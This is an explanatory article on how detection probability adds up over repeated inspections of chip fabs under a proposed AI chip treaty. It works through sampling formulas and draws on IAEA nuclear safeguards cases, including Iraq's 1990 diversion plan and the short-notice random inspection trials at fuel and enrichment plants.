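# Cumulative detection probability in repeated chip-fab inspections under an AI treaty

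## What one fab inspection can catch and how visits add up

An international agreement to limit AI chips would need some check on the factories that make them. Its drafters would have to decide how often inspectors visit each factory and how many silicon wafers they test each time. A single visit with a modest sample will usually miss a carefully hidden production run. Each later visit gives inspectors another chance to find that run, and the *cumulative detection probability* is the chance that at least one visit does. The calculation is simple, and nuclear inspectors use it routinely, but if applied carelessly it gives probabilities far higher than real inspections can achieve.

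Several recent proposals would send inspectors into chip factories. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists on-site inspections as a way to verify that a plant makes only authorised designs, or no more than an agreed number of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes draft treaty text under which monitoring starts at fabrication, but it leaves the methods to an annex still to be written. No such agreement is in force, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist. The American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, a Nautilus interview about an October 2026 proposal to stop making training-capable chips for perhaps ten years.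 The calculations here are therefore worked examples with invented inputs.

### Wafers, lots and undeclared runs

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips on discs of silicon called wafers. Each wafer holds many copies of a chip, called dies. Wafers move through the plant in boxes that protect them from contamination and breakage, usually in batches of 25 called lots. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) defines cycle time as the time from a lot's release into the plant until it leaves after the last step of its recipe. This includes waiting and transport as well as processing.

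The cycle time for leading-edge chips is months long. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days as typical for the 2-nanometre generation, reporting on a presentation by Rapidus, a young Japanese contract chipmaker. Rapidus claimed that its own process would take 50 days, or 15 for urgent "hot lots". It planned to start mass production only in 2027, so the 50- and 15-day figures are promises, and it had an interest in making the typical cycle time look long.

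Cycle time also determines how many wafers an inspector finds on the premises. SemiWiki reported that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's Fab 20 was expected to produce 20,000 to 25,000 wafers a month in early 2-nanometre production. If each wafer spends 120 days in the building, the plant holds four months of output at any moment, or some 80,000 to 100,000 wafers in 3,200 to 4,000 lots.

Among them might be an undeclared run, meaning production that the plant's operator, possibly on its government's orders, hides from the inspectorate or labels as something else. False labels are more likely in a busy fab, because the processes that make AI chips also make phone chips. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to tell the two apart easily, because AI chips have large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Those features describe a finished product, but an inspector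 inside the fab has less to go on, because the memory is on separate dies that are joined to the processor only at packaging, and a wafer a few weeks into its route has only the lowest layers of the design on it.

Visits to a declared fab cannot expose a secret one, so a high detection probability at known fabs does not rule out a violation elsewhere. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), covert fabs become feasible once an agreement tries to control small amounts of computing power, though they would still be easier to find than hidden facilities for using the chips. The nuclear record gives some reason for caution. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that a system designed around declared nuclear facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

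### The chance that one visit succeeds

Suppose that a fraction f of the wafers open to sampling belongs to an undeclared run. This is the hidden share. An inspector who picks one wafer at random picks an undeclared one with probability f. The examination then reveals it for what it is with probability r, the per-wafer sensitivity. One draw therefore exposes the run with probability f·r and misses it with probability 1 − f·r. For the run to survive a visit at which the inspector examines n wafers, every one of the n draws has to miss, which happens with probability (1 − f·r)^n. What remains is the per-visit detection probability:

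p = 1 − (1 − f·r)^n

If an undeclared run fills one wafer in a hundred and a test recognises an undeclared wafer half the time, f·r is 0.005, and a sample of 21 wafers gives p = 10%. Doubling the sample to 42 raises p to 19%. Keeping 21 wafers but improving the test until it never fails has the same effect, because p is roughly n·f·r when it is low. Until r reaches 1, spending on a better test therefore raises p in the same way as spending on a larger sample.

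The formula does not include the size of the fab, so a sample of 21 wafers is as likely to include an undeclared one among 100,000 wafers as among 10,000 if the undeclared share, f, is the same. But a given number of undeclared wafers is harder to find in a bigger fab, because f is smaller there.

How the inspector draws the sample does matter, because wafers travel in lots and an operator would probably fill whole lots with undeclared product. Testing all 25 wafers from one box therefore reveals little more than testing one of them. In the example above, such a visit succeeds about 1% of the time, which is the chance that the box holds undeclared product. Testing one wafer from each of 25 different lots takes the same laboratory work and succeeds about 12% of the time.

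In a small population every draw changes what is left, and the exact form is hypergeometric. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, set it out for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civil nuclear plants. With D undeclared wafers among N, and "choose(a, b)" for the number of ways to pick b things from a, it reads:

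p = 1 − Σ over i of [choose(D, i) · choose(N − D, n − i) / choose(N, n)] · (1 − r)^i

The bracket is the probability that the sample contains exactly i undeclared wafers, and (1 − r)^i is the probability that the test misses all of them. With a perfect test and one bad item among 100, an inspector needs 90 draws for a 90% chance of finding it. *Quantifying Late Detection in MC&A for Item Inventories*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory training module on material control and accounting (MC&A), gives the same figure in its sample-size tables. For the same 90% chance, ten bad items among 1,000 require 205 draws, and a hidden share of 1% in a population so large that the draws hardly deplete it requires 230. The simple formula therefore overstates the number of draws needed, but the error is negligible at a fab with tens of thousands of wafers.

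Two features of the nuclear version carry over. Bevill and colleagues define detection probability assuming a diversion has taken place, so p is the chance of catching a violation that exists. It doesn't measure how likely the operator is to commit one. They also let the operator choose whether to take a little from many items or a lot from a few. The IAEA calculates the detection probability across this whole range and reports the lowest. In a fab, the operator likewise chooses f, so a designer who picks a convenient value for it is assuming that the operator will cooperate.

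The worst-case detection probability can be low even when inspectors take many measurements. Bevill and colleagues worked through an example of a large uranium enrichment plant with 1,800 cylinders, where inspectors make 137 measurements of varying precision. In the worst case, the operator takes about a fifth of the diverted material from the depleted cylinders and the rest from the enriched ones, and the detection probability is 11.2%. The inputs are synthetic, though Bevill and colleagues describe them as representative of real calculations. A starting assumption of 10% per visit is therefore not too pessimistic.

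### From one visit to a series

If one visit misses a violation with probability 1 − p, two visits both miss it with probability (1 − p)², and K visits all miss it with probability (1 − p)^K. The cumulative detection probability is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^K

At p = 10%, ten visits give a 65% chance of detection. The ten chances don't add up to 100% because a visit contributes only if all the earlier ones have missed. The first visit adds ten percentage points, the tenth fewer than four, and the twenty-second about one.

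To find how many visits a treaty needs, its designers choose a target confidence C and require that the chance of missing every time be no more than 1 − C. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^K = 1 − C gives:

K = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole visit. At p = 10%, the answers are 22 visits for 90%, 29 for 95% and 44 for 99%. Moving from 90% to 99% doubles the work, and so would moving from 99% to 99.99%. When p is small, a quick estimate is 2.3/p visits for 90%, 3/p for 95% and 4.6/p for 99%.

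| Chance per visit (p) | Detected within 10 visits | Visits for 90% | Visits for 95% | Visits for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 10% | 65% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 20% | 89% | 11 | 14 | 21 |
| 30% | 97% | 7 | 9 | 13 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 4 | 5 | 7 |

No formula supplies C, so the parties to a chip treaty would have to agree on a value. IAEA (1985), a booklet on how the agency applied safeguards at nuclear plants, gave a detection probability of 90–95% as the planning figure for accounting measures. The agency described this and its other goals as products of "technico-political judgement and consensus". Parties to a chip treaty might well settle on a different figure. A 65% chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating if the penalties are severe, but even 95% may be too low if a single successful run would defeat the purpose of the agreement.

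The Oak Ridge module gives an example of compounding from a much higher starting point. An insider who has a 0.10 chance of escaping one inventory has a 0.01 chance of escaping two and a 0.001 chance of escaping three. Each inventory has a 90% chance of detection, so the second and third add comparatively little. If each fab inspection has a 10% chance of detection, it takes 22 visits to reach the 90% that one inventory provides.

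At one visit a year, 22 visits take 22 years, and a violation present throughout a ten-year agreement would have a 35% chance of going undetected. Quarterly visits reach 22 in five and a half years and total 40 over the decade, which gives a cumulative detection probability of 98.5%. Monthly visits pass 90% before the end of the second year.

The formulas also have something odd to offer the drafter with two numbers to settle. Put the expression for p into the cumulative formula, and it becomes

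1 − (1 − f·r)^(n·K)

in which only the product n·K appears. Twenty-one wafers at each of 22 visits make 462 wafers, and 462 wafers tested at a single visit would give the same 90%. As far as eventual detection goes, frequency and sample size are interchangeable, and the drafter could choose whichever is cheaper. The case for preferring many small visits, or a few large ones, has to come from elsewhere: from the wish to discover a violation early, from the cost of sending inspectors, or from the ways in which real inspections depart from the formula.

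The same reasoning applies to an operator deciding how quickly to make a given number of undeclared wafers. Suppose visits are quarterly, with 21 wafers tested each time and r at one half. A run that takes up 1% of the plant for ten years faces 40 visits at p = 10%, and the chance of discovery is 98.5%. The operator could make the same number of wafers in two and a half years by taking up 4% of the plant. That run faces ten visits at p = 35%, and the chance of discovery is 98.6%. The slower run is less likely to be caught at each visit but faces more visits, and the two effects roughly cancel. Changing pace helps the operator only if the run can avoid the visits altogether.

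### Conditions for the formula

The cumulative formula holds under four conditions, which the cases that follow test against the record of other inspection regimes.

*The violation is present at every visit.* This assumption is reasonable for the Oak Ridge storekeeper, since an item that a thief has removed is still missing at the next count. But wafers leave the fab when they are finished, and much of the evidence leaves with them. The assumption therefore holds for a violation that continues with fresh lots for years, but not for a campaign of some weeks or months. The IAEA has long planned for both kinds of violation. Its 1985 booklet covers the whole range from abrupt diversion, within days or weeks, to protracted diversion in many small amounts over a year.

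The chance of detecting a batch depends on how long it stays in the fab. Assume that visits come every 91 days and that each has a p = 10% chance of detecting a batch that is present. A batch that needs 120 days will be there for one or two visits, so its chance of being detected is between 10% and 19%. A batch of hot lots that finishes in 15 days has about a one in six chance of being there for a visit, so its chance of being detected is below 2%. Further years of inspections don't raise that chance, because later visits can't find a batch that has already left.

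*Visits come at moments the operator cannot foresee.* The one chance in six in the last example depends on the operator not knowing the date. An operator who knows it can start the 15-day batch the morning after the inspectors leave, and the chance drops to zero. Foreknowledge also helps a persistent violator, who can move boxes out of the sampling area or relabel them before the visit. The IAEA's booklet noted that a fraction of routine inspections may be unannounced, but the cumulative formula would need all of them to be effectively unpredictable.

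Multiplying the visits' chances of missing assumes that they are independent. The Oak Ridge module illustrates compounding with Russian roulette, where multiplying is justified because the player spins the cylinder before every game. Fab visits are independent if inspectors draw a fresh random sample each time and the test fails only by chance. A disguise that exploits a fixed weakness in the test will defeat it again on the next visit. If the detection probability p varies from visit to visit, the chances of missing still multiply, and the cumulative probability is one minus their product. Bevill and colleagues combine the probabilities for different groups of nuclear material within one plant in the same way.

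A wafer may look wrong because of a clerical error, a test structure or an unfamiliar design, so finding one does not always prove a violation, although the calculations so far have assumed that it does. According to the IAEA's booklet, anomalies generally have entirely innocent causes, such as mistakes in recording or measurement. The agency's planning figure for false alarms was below 5%. The probability of a false alarm grows over repeated visits by the same formula as the probability of detection. If each visit to a compliant plant has a false alarm probability of a = 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 68% over 22 visits and 90% over 44.

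The inspectorate can follow up each anomaly, as the IAEA does, and the agency reported that this brings the final false alarm rate far below 5%. It can instead require stronger evidence before it counts a result as a finding. The IAEA, for example, counts an item as defective only when its measured value is more than three standard deviations from the declared one. A stricter threshold reduces a, but it also reduces r and therefore p, and every visit count in the table depends on p.

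## Iraq in 1990: inspections on a known calendar

In mid-August 1990, soon after the invasion of Kuwait, the Iraqi leadership ordered its scientists to build a nuclear weapon from uranium that the IAEA was already inspecting. The uranium was fuel for two research reactors at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre south of Baghdad that inspectors visited twice a year. An operator who knows when inspectors will come can try to fit a violation between two visits. The cumulative formula requires the violation to be present at every visit and the visits to be a surprise, and neither condition then holds. Iraq had that opportunity, although there is little evidence that it planned around the inspection dates.

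### What Iraq planned to do with the fuel

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains at least 20%, and bomb designers prefer about 90%. In *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, Albright (1997) used Iraqi documents, interviews and his own part in the post-war inspections to reconstruct Iraq's plan to divert HEU. According to his chapter on what inspectors came to call the crash programme, reproduced on exportcontrols.info, Iraq meant to divert 39.5 kilograms of HEU in 175 fuel elements with an average enrichment of about 84%.

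The scientists planned to dissolve the fuel, extract the uranium with solvents and turn it into metal. Before the last step, they would pass part of the uranium through about 50 centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to raise the share of uranium-235. They built the extraction plant at Tuwaitha itself, inside "hot cells", shielded rooms for handling radioactive material. They intended to process one fuel element a day, starting with fuel that had spent little or no time in a reactor, because it was the easiest to handle. At that rate the whole stock would have taken almost six months.

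General Hussein Kamel, who ran Iraq's weapons programmes, wanted a finished device within six months, by the end of February 1991. The work ran late, and the extraction plant was ready only on the eve of the American-led bombing campaign, which began on 17 January 1991. By then the staff had cut the ends off a single fuel element. The bombing destroyed the building and left Iraq without the equipment to process the fuel. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) records the Director General's conclusion that the fuel was "not left as it was out of respect for legal commitments".

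Inspectors had visited during the preparations. On 27 November 1990 the IAEA announced that it had carried out an inspection in Iraq and could account for all the material under safeguards, a British minister told Parliament the following week (Hansard, 1990). That finding was correct. The hidden share in the formula was still zero, so even a perfect examination of every fuel element would have found nothing missing.

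The work on the hot cells might have revealed the plan, but inspectors had little chance of seeing that work. Thorne (1992) wrote in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the areas under inspection took up not much more than a quarter of the site and were chiefly the two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. After the war, inspectors found the irradiated HEU buried in pits in farmland, where Iraq had moved it at the height of the bombing, and they eventually accounted for all of it. They learned what Iraq had meant to do with it only in August 1995, when Kamel defected to Jordan and Iraq began to release documents it had withheld.

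### How far the plan relied on the inspection dates

Iraq almost certainly knew when to expect inspectors. Hansard records that another British minister said in May 1990 that the most recent inspection had taken place in early April, and that the IAEA and the state concerned kept future dates confidential between themselves. This implies that Iraq knew the dates. Khidir Hamza, a senior Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, recalled in *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* (Middle East Policy Council) that staff rehearsed answers for days before each visit and led inspectors along routes that avoided the secret buildings.

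The same article reports Iraq's admission that it intended to divert the fuel after the routine inspection of November 1990. This is the most direct link between the plan and the inspection calendar, but it is a secondary account, and the inspection may not have been the reason for the timing. The deadline and the unfinished plant are enough to explain why Iraq had not diverted any fuel before January. The IAEA also judged that the diversion was part of an improvised response to the invasion crisis, because Iraq would have begun work on a suitable missile much earlier if it had always intended to use the fuel. Albright notes strong suspicions that the option predated the crisis, though without documents to confirm them.

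The dates only partly support the idea that Iraq planned around inspections. A bomb finished by the end of February would have fitted between the November visit and one in the spring, but the plan as it actually ran would not have. If the plant had started on 17 January and kept to one element a day, Iraq would have processed about 80 of the 175 elements by early April, or about 130 by late May. With 80 elements gone, an inspector who checked five at random would have had a 95% chance of picking at least one missing element, unless Iraq had replaced them with convincing dummies.

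Such a discovery would probably have come before Iraq had a weapon. Several inspectors told Albright that Iraq could have finished a device by the end of 1991, perhaps by the middle of the year, while Iraqi scientists told the IAEA that they could not have assembled one before the end of 1992. The fuel would still have been missing at the next visit, so inspectors could have detected its absence then. The Iraqi plan therefore depended more on finishing a weapon before being discovered than on avoiding discovery altogether.

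### How conversion time sets the interval between visits

The IAEA had rules meant to prevent late discovery. They start from the *conversion time*, the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The *detection time*, which is the longest acceptable delay between a diversion and its discovery, should roughly match it. From these the agency derives a *timeliness goal* for each kind of material, and the goals guide how often inspectors visit. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, sets out the figures from the agency's glossary:

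| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Unirradiated compounds of plutonium or HEU | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or HEU in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

According to the IAEA's 1985 booklet, the goals in force before the Iraqi case were similar, ranging from up to four weeks for unirradiated HEU and plutonium to twelve months for low-enriched and natural uranium. The one-month goal for HEU still applies, and the agency reminded Iran of it in a July 2025 letter quoted in IAEA (2025).

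An operator who diverts material the day after a visit has until the next one before anybody can notice. If visits are T weeks apart and conversion takes c weeks, the operator finishes before the next visit whenever c is less than T. Governments need time to respond after inspectors discover the loss, so T should be no longer than c minus the response time. If conversion takes twelve weeks and a response takes four, visits should be at most eight weeks apart. This assumes that the first visit after the diversion detects it.

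Cochran, who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argues that the agency's goals fail this test. One month is longer than the seven to ten days needed to convert HEU metal, which he thinks is a fair estimate because Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He also argues that a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to work. Shorter intervals between inspections would not solve that problem, because negotiations take months and the material can be converted in ten days.

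For conversion time, the agency deliberately makes the pessimistic assumption that the state has already built and tested its secret plant and made every other part of the bomb. Iraq had not, so its crash programme needed many months rather than weeks. But it spent August to January building the plant, and once the plant was finished, the assumption would have been much closer to the truth.

Tuwaitha was inspected every six months, less often than the goals of four weeks for unirradiated HEU and three months for irradiated HEU. The four-week goal applied to facilities that held at least one "significant quantity" of material, which for HEU is 25 kilograms. Tuwaitha's unirradiated HEU alone was below that threshold. The IAEA later removed fresh fuel containing 11.3 kilograms of uranium-235, and a breakdown in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* adds up to 12.6 kilograms.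 But the whole HEU stock contained about 33 kilograms of uranium-235, and the number of visits would have doubled if the agency had applied the three-month goal to that stock. Cochran says that limited resources and resistance from member states keep actual inspection frequencies below the goals.

For a chip treaty, the equivalent of conversion time would be the time from when an undeclared wafer enters the fab to when its chips are in use in a data centre. The drafters would have to estimate that period before they could judge whether quarterly visits were frequent enough.

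### Fixed and random dates

Iraq's diversion would have left a permanent gap in the fuel store, but a violation that leaves no trace can go undetected if inspections follow a fixed calendar. If inspectors visit every 26 weeks and an operator starts a 20-week campaign the day after each visit, every campaign ends about six weeks before they return. Over ten years, inspectors would make 20 visits and see none of the campaigns.

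Now suppose that the inspectorate still makes two visits a year but draws each date at random, independently of the other. A 20-week campaign within the year covers 20 of its 52 weeks, so one random visit misses it with probability 1 − 20/52. Both miss it with the square of that, and the chance that at least one visit falls during the campaign is:

1 − (1 − 20/52)² ≈ 62%

That is the chance that inspectors are on site at the right time, and they still have to find something. If a visit during the campaign has a detection probability of p = 10%, each random visit exposes the campaign with probability 0.10 × 20/52, or just under 4%, and the pair does so with probability 7.5%. For an operator who runs one such campaign every year, the ten-year totals differ widely:

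| Situation, with two visits a year and p = 10% | Detected within ten years |
|---|---|
| Violation present at every visit | 88% |
| 20-week campaign each year, random dates | 54% |
| 20-week campaign each year, fixed and known dates | 0% |

When an operator knows the inspection dates and can finish a violation between two visits, p is zero at every visit, so cumulative detection probability stays at zero for as long as the treaty lasts. Larger samples and better tests do not change this.

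The next inspection can still find a 20-week campaign if evidence of it survives for at least another six weeks. The effective length of a violation is therefore the length of the campaign plus the life of its longest-lasting trace, and the operator is safe only if that total is shorter than the gap between inspections. At a fab, such a trace might be a purchase of blank wafers that doesn't match declared output, if inspectors can see accurate records.

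Fixed inspection dates work better than random ones against long campaigns. With visits every 26 weeks, at least one is certain to fall within a 30-week campaign, whereas two random dates would achieve this only 82% of the time. Regular visits are certain to overlap any campaign longer than the gap between them, which is a reason to add random visits to a regular schedule instead of replacing it. But shorter production runs can fit between regular visits. A 120-day batch of wafers could not avoid quarterly visits, but it would fit between fixed six-monthly ones with two months to spare. In the same six months, an operator who could run the 15-day hot lots that Rapidus promises could finish twelve batches in succession.

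The 62% also holds only if the operator can't use earlier visits to decide when to run the campaign. An operator who knows that inspectors are entitled to exactly two visits a year can wait until after the second to start.

### Unannounced access after the war

A random inspection date is useful only if the operator learns of it too late to react. Inspectors in Iraq found this out in June 1991, while working under Security Council Resolution 687, which gave them far wider powers than ordinary safeguards. According to Thorne, they asked to enter a military camp where they knew Iraq had taken uranium enrichment equipment. Iraqi officials refused, then let them in three days later, when no trace of the equipment remained. The inspectors traced it to another camp and arrived there without warning. Guards stopped them at the gate, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving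 by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment.

The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) reports that the mission made short-notice inspections at six sites, in addition to the continuing work at Tuwaitha. Iraq denied access and removed material at two of the six. The photographs helped the team conclude that Iraq had been running an undeclared enrichment programme, and on 18 July the agency's Board of Governors found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement.

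From August 1994 the IAEA kept inspectors in Iraq continuously. They carried out more than 300 monitoring inspections in the year to August 1996. Most were unannounced, one took place at night, and more than 30 were at sites they had not inspected before. By September 1997 the total had passed 1,000, according to Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate's *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997). The inspectors found no prohibited activity. They did not always get in immediately when they arrived without notice. In July 1996 officials kept a joint team waiting for about two hours at a factory inside an army camp.

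The agency obtained those rights through Security Council resolutions imposed on a defeated country, and other states had not agreed to them. In October 1995 the Director General told the Council that inspectors in the agency's wider system needed more information and freer access to sites. By then the agency had begun to collect environmental samples, which can reveal traces of past work, and to receive reports on imports and exports of relevant items. It was also pursuing further changes through a reform programme called "93+2". Advance notice continued, however, and in 2025 the IAEA told Iran that it would keep giving notice of inspections at facilities that the year's military attacks had not affected.

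## Nuclear fuel and enrichment plants: random visits and holding times

Iraq's reactor fuel sat in storage, so a diversion would have left a gap for the next inspector to find. At a nuclear fuel plant, as at a chip fab, the material keeps moving. Uranium arrives in cylinders and leaves as finished fuel, and inspectors who visit in October cannot measure what left in August. During the 1980s, safeguards analysts worked out how a few visits could still support a conclusion about everything the plant made between them. Their method combines surprise visits with a sealed record of the operator's claims, and requires the operator to keep items on site for a while before using or shipping them.

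### Declaring first, choosing afterwards

These visits are called short-notice random inspections. The inspectorate draws the dates at random and gives the plant a couple of hours' warning or none. Each day, the operator reports what the plant has received, finished and shipped. The reports go into a "mailbox", typically a tamper-resistant computer, and the operator cannot change an entry after making it. When inspectors arrive, they open the mailbox and measure a random selection of the items it lists.

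Two analysts at Brookhaven, a US government laboratory, proposed the mailbox in 1984 for a centrifuge plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. One of them later co-wrote *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection* (Sanborn and Lu), which explains that they proposed it because the number of plants under safeguards was growing and the IAEA's inspection budget was not.

Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues (1994), in *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification*, give three conditions for treating a random sample as evidence about a plant's whole output. Inspectors must have a chance of picking any item. The operator must declare each item's contents before knowing which items the inspectors will check. And the operator must not alter an item after learning that inspectors have chosen it.

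In practice, it is hard to give every item a chance of being inspected. A cylinder that arrives on Monday and goes into the process on Tuesday will escape inspection unless inspectors come almost daily. The operator therefore agrees to keep each item available for a minimum period after declaring it, called the *holding time*. The time an item actually stays is its *residence time*. The inspectorate lists possible visit dates, close enough together that every item is on site for at least one of them, and picks the real dates at random. With a holding time of seven days, one possible date a week is enough.

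Prior declaration stops the operator from adjusting its records to match the sample. Without it, an operator could remove uranium from many cylinders, wait for the inspectors to name the ones they wanted to weigh, and correct the books for those alone. Later changes are banned because an operator given a day could refill a chosen cylinder or replace a dummy fuel assembly with a real one. Inspectors can put temporary seals on the chosen items until they measure them.

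If all three conditions hold, inspectors can also use the sample to draw conclusions about items that came and went between visits. Suppose one in ten of a plant's fuel assemblies is a dummy and inspectors measure 40 assemblies over several visits. The chance that all 40 are genuine is 0.9^40, or 1.5%. The formula is the same as for sampling wafers at a single visit, but the population is now everything the plant made over several months instead of what was in the building.

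### Six months at the Westinghouse plant

The IAEA first tried random visits at a General Electric fuel plant in the United States in 1989 and 1990. Inspectors arrived on two hours' notice, but there was no mailbox. They also could not measure complete fuel assemblies, so they measured individual rods and followed them, as far as possible, into the assemblies. According to Sanborn and Lu, the agency did not reach its goal of verifying everything that flowed through the plant, evidently in part because it had no mailbox.

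The second trial, in 1993, used a mailbox at Westinghouse's plant in Columbia, South Carolina, which made fuel assemblies for power reactors from natural and low-enriched uranium. The trial covered the cylinders of uranium hexafluoride coming in and the finished assemblies going out. The mailbox was an ordinary desktop computer in a sealed aluminium box, with one opening for the floppy-disk drive and another for the cables. The keyboard stayed locked inside. Each day the staff loaded a diskette of new entries and faxed the same data to Vienna. They recorded a "birth" when a cylinder arrived or an assembly was complete, and a "death" when they connected the cylinder to the process or packed the assembly. They also entered shipments and corrections to the accounts. In six months the computer logged about 2,700 entries for some 1,000 assemblies.

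From March onwards, the staff declared about 80% of assemblies one day after finishing them and another 15% after three days, mostly because nobody submitted data at weekends. The birth and death entries for only about ten assemblies reached the mailbox on the same day, which left inspectors no chance to pick them.

Inspectors made eight visits between March and August, all without warning. In most cases they came straight from Canada, where the agency has a regional office, according to *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* (1995), a later paper on the trial. Their routine was the same each time:

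- They unsealed the box, copied the entries made since the last visit and sealed it again.
- Software on a portable computer combined those entries with the stock recorded at the previous visit, to work out what should now be on site.
- The inspectors drew a random sample from the items still within their planned residence time.
- They went to the stores, counted and identified items, and sealed the chosen ones for measurement, usually on the second or third day.

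The inspectors took about three hours after arriving to identify the assemblies they wanted, including an hour and a quarter for the plant to print its stock lists.

On average the mailbox listed 160 assemblies in stock, about 24 of them still within the planned residence time. The inspectors checked the tags of those 24, tested about three with a gamma-ray detector and measured about two others more precisely with a neutron instrument. Restricting the choice to the newest assemblies gives an assembly that leaves after a week the same chance of selection as one that waits three months, but it keeps the sample small. Eight visits with about five measurements each cover some 40 assemblies out of 1,000. If 100 of the 1,000 had been dummies scattered at random, the inspectors would almost certainly have measured at least one. With ten dummies, the chance would have been about a third.

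The mailbox, the plant's lists and the items in the stores did not always agree. Fishbone and colleagues attributed the discrepancies to continued plant operation during the visits, software limitations, items that inspectors could not reach, and data errors. Inspectors resolved them by checking source documents and questioning staff.

The assemblies' actual time on site was the weakest part of the trial. The plan assumed a residence time of seven days from February to June and four days in July and August. About 40% of the assemblies that Westinghouse packed during the trial stayed for seven days or fewer, 20% for four days or fewer, and 1.5% for a single day. The company's production needs came first, so the planned times were not minimums in practice.

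A short stay makes an item much less likely to be present for an inspection. If eight visits fall at random within six months, an assembly that stays 30 days has about a 76% chance of being there for at least one. The chance is 27% for a stay of seven days, 16% for four days and 4% for one. Sanborn and Lu call the trial largely successful and mention only "a small percentage" of items that inspectors could not have verified. That verdict is fair if the operator is honest. But an operator who decides which assemblies leave early can make sure they are the dummies, and 1.5% of 1,000 is still 15 assemblies. *Detection probabilities for random inspection in variable flow situations* (1994), another Brookhaven paper, calculates the chances from realistic schedules and residence times. Such averages are safe to use only if the operator treats genuine and false items alike. If the operator cheats,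 the chance of detection depends on the shortest stay the plant permits, so the holding time has to be a firm rule.

Fishbone and colleagues concluded that unannounced visits and the mailbox are both feasible at a large fuel plant. Their study tested the procedure and could not measure how often it would detect cheating.

A third trial, at the ABB Atom fuel plant in Sweden in 1995 and 1996, worked around the problem of short holding times. The plant declared a week's work in advance, and inspectors could reach the process area within 30 minutes and sample almost all the material in the building, including material still in process. The departure time of a finished assembly therefore mattered less, because inspectors could have sampled its uranium at an earlier stage. But the plant grouped its material by customer order, so an operator might have moved uranium from one order to another to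 cover a gap, and the agency could not afford enough measurements for an adequate detection probability. The official account was still optimistic and recorded that the operator liked the approach.

### Trading visits against holding days

Enrichment plants, which use centrifuges to raise the proportion of uranium-235, give an operator more ways to cheat. The operator can divert some of the declared product, run undeclared uranium through the centrifuges to make extra product, or enrich uranium beyond the declared level. At Brookhaven, Boyer, Gordon and Jo designed a scheme to detect the first two, described in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (2006). They worked to the IAEA's goal for low-enriched uranium, which is a 50% chance of detecting within a year the diversion of 75 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency's 1985 planning figure for accounting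 measures was much higher, at 90–95%.

For declared cylinders they adapted the 1984 mailbox calculation. Slightly simplified, the yearly chance of finding a falsified cylinder is

(visits per year) × (days the cylinder is open to inspection ÷ 365) × (chance of picking it if it is there)

If inspectors make 14 three-day visits a year and the holding time is 14 days, a cylinder is open to inspection for about 17 days. If the possible visit dates are 17 days apart, there are between 21 and 22 of them in a year, and each cylinder is on site for one. Drawing 14 of those dates at random gives a cylinder a 65% chance of being on site during an inspection. If inspectors then have a 75% chance of choosing it for measurement, the overall chance that they measure it is 49%. Boyer and colleagues mostly set the chance of choosing it between 60% and 80%, and their full formula also includes the time needed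 to fill a cylinder.

They calculated four combinations for a plant of medium size, each meant to reach about 50%:

| Visits per year | Holding time | Length of each visit | Visits × holding days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 days | 5 days | 192 |
| 10 | 20 days | 3 days | 200 |
| 14 | 14 days | 3 days | 196 |
| 18 | 11 days | 2 days | 198 |

The last column, which is not in their paper, hardly changes. A treaty that halves either the number of visits or the holding time has to double the other. A second calculation method, which Nishimura had developed at a Japanese fuel company, gave similar results.

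Boyer and colleagues thought 10 to 14 visits would suit both sides. With six visits, operators would have to keep cylinders for a month, which they probably would not accept. With 18, the agency would make more trips than it wanted. This range rests on a judgement of what each side would accept, and the paper does not estimate either side's costs. Under the existing arrangement, the agency made 11 monthly visits and one annual stocktaking, with a holding time of about 30 days. Operators sometimes asked inspectors to come early so that a shipment could leave on time. The random scheme with 14 visits would have halved the holding time but required a few more trips.

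### Violations that last only so long

Holding times don't help inspectors find cylinders that the operator never declares. An operator who runs undeclared uranium through the plant has to connect extra cylinders to the pipework, and inspectors can find them only while they are connected. In the Brookhaven scheme, the operator records every connection and disconnection in the mailbox almost as it happens. Inspectors arrive at random times and compare the cylinders they see with these records. Cameras at the connection points show whether anybody removes a cylinder between the announcement of the visit and the inspectors' entry.

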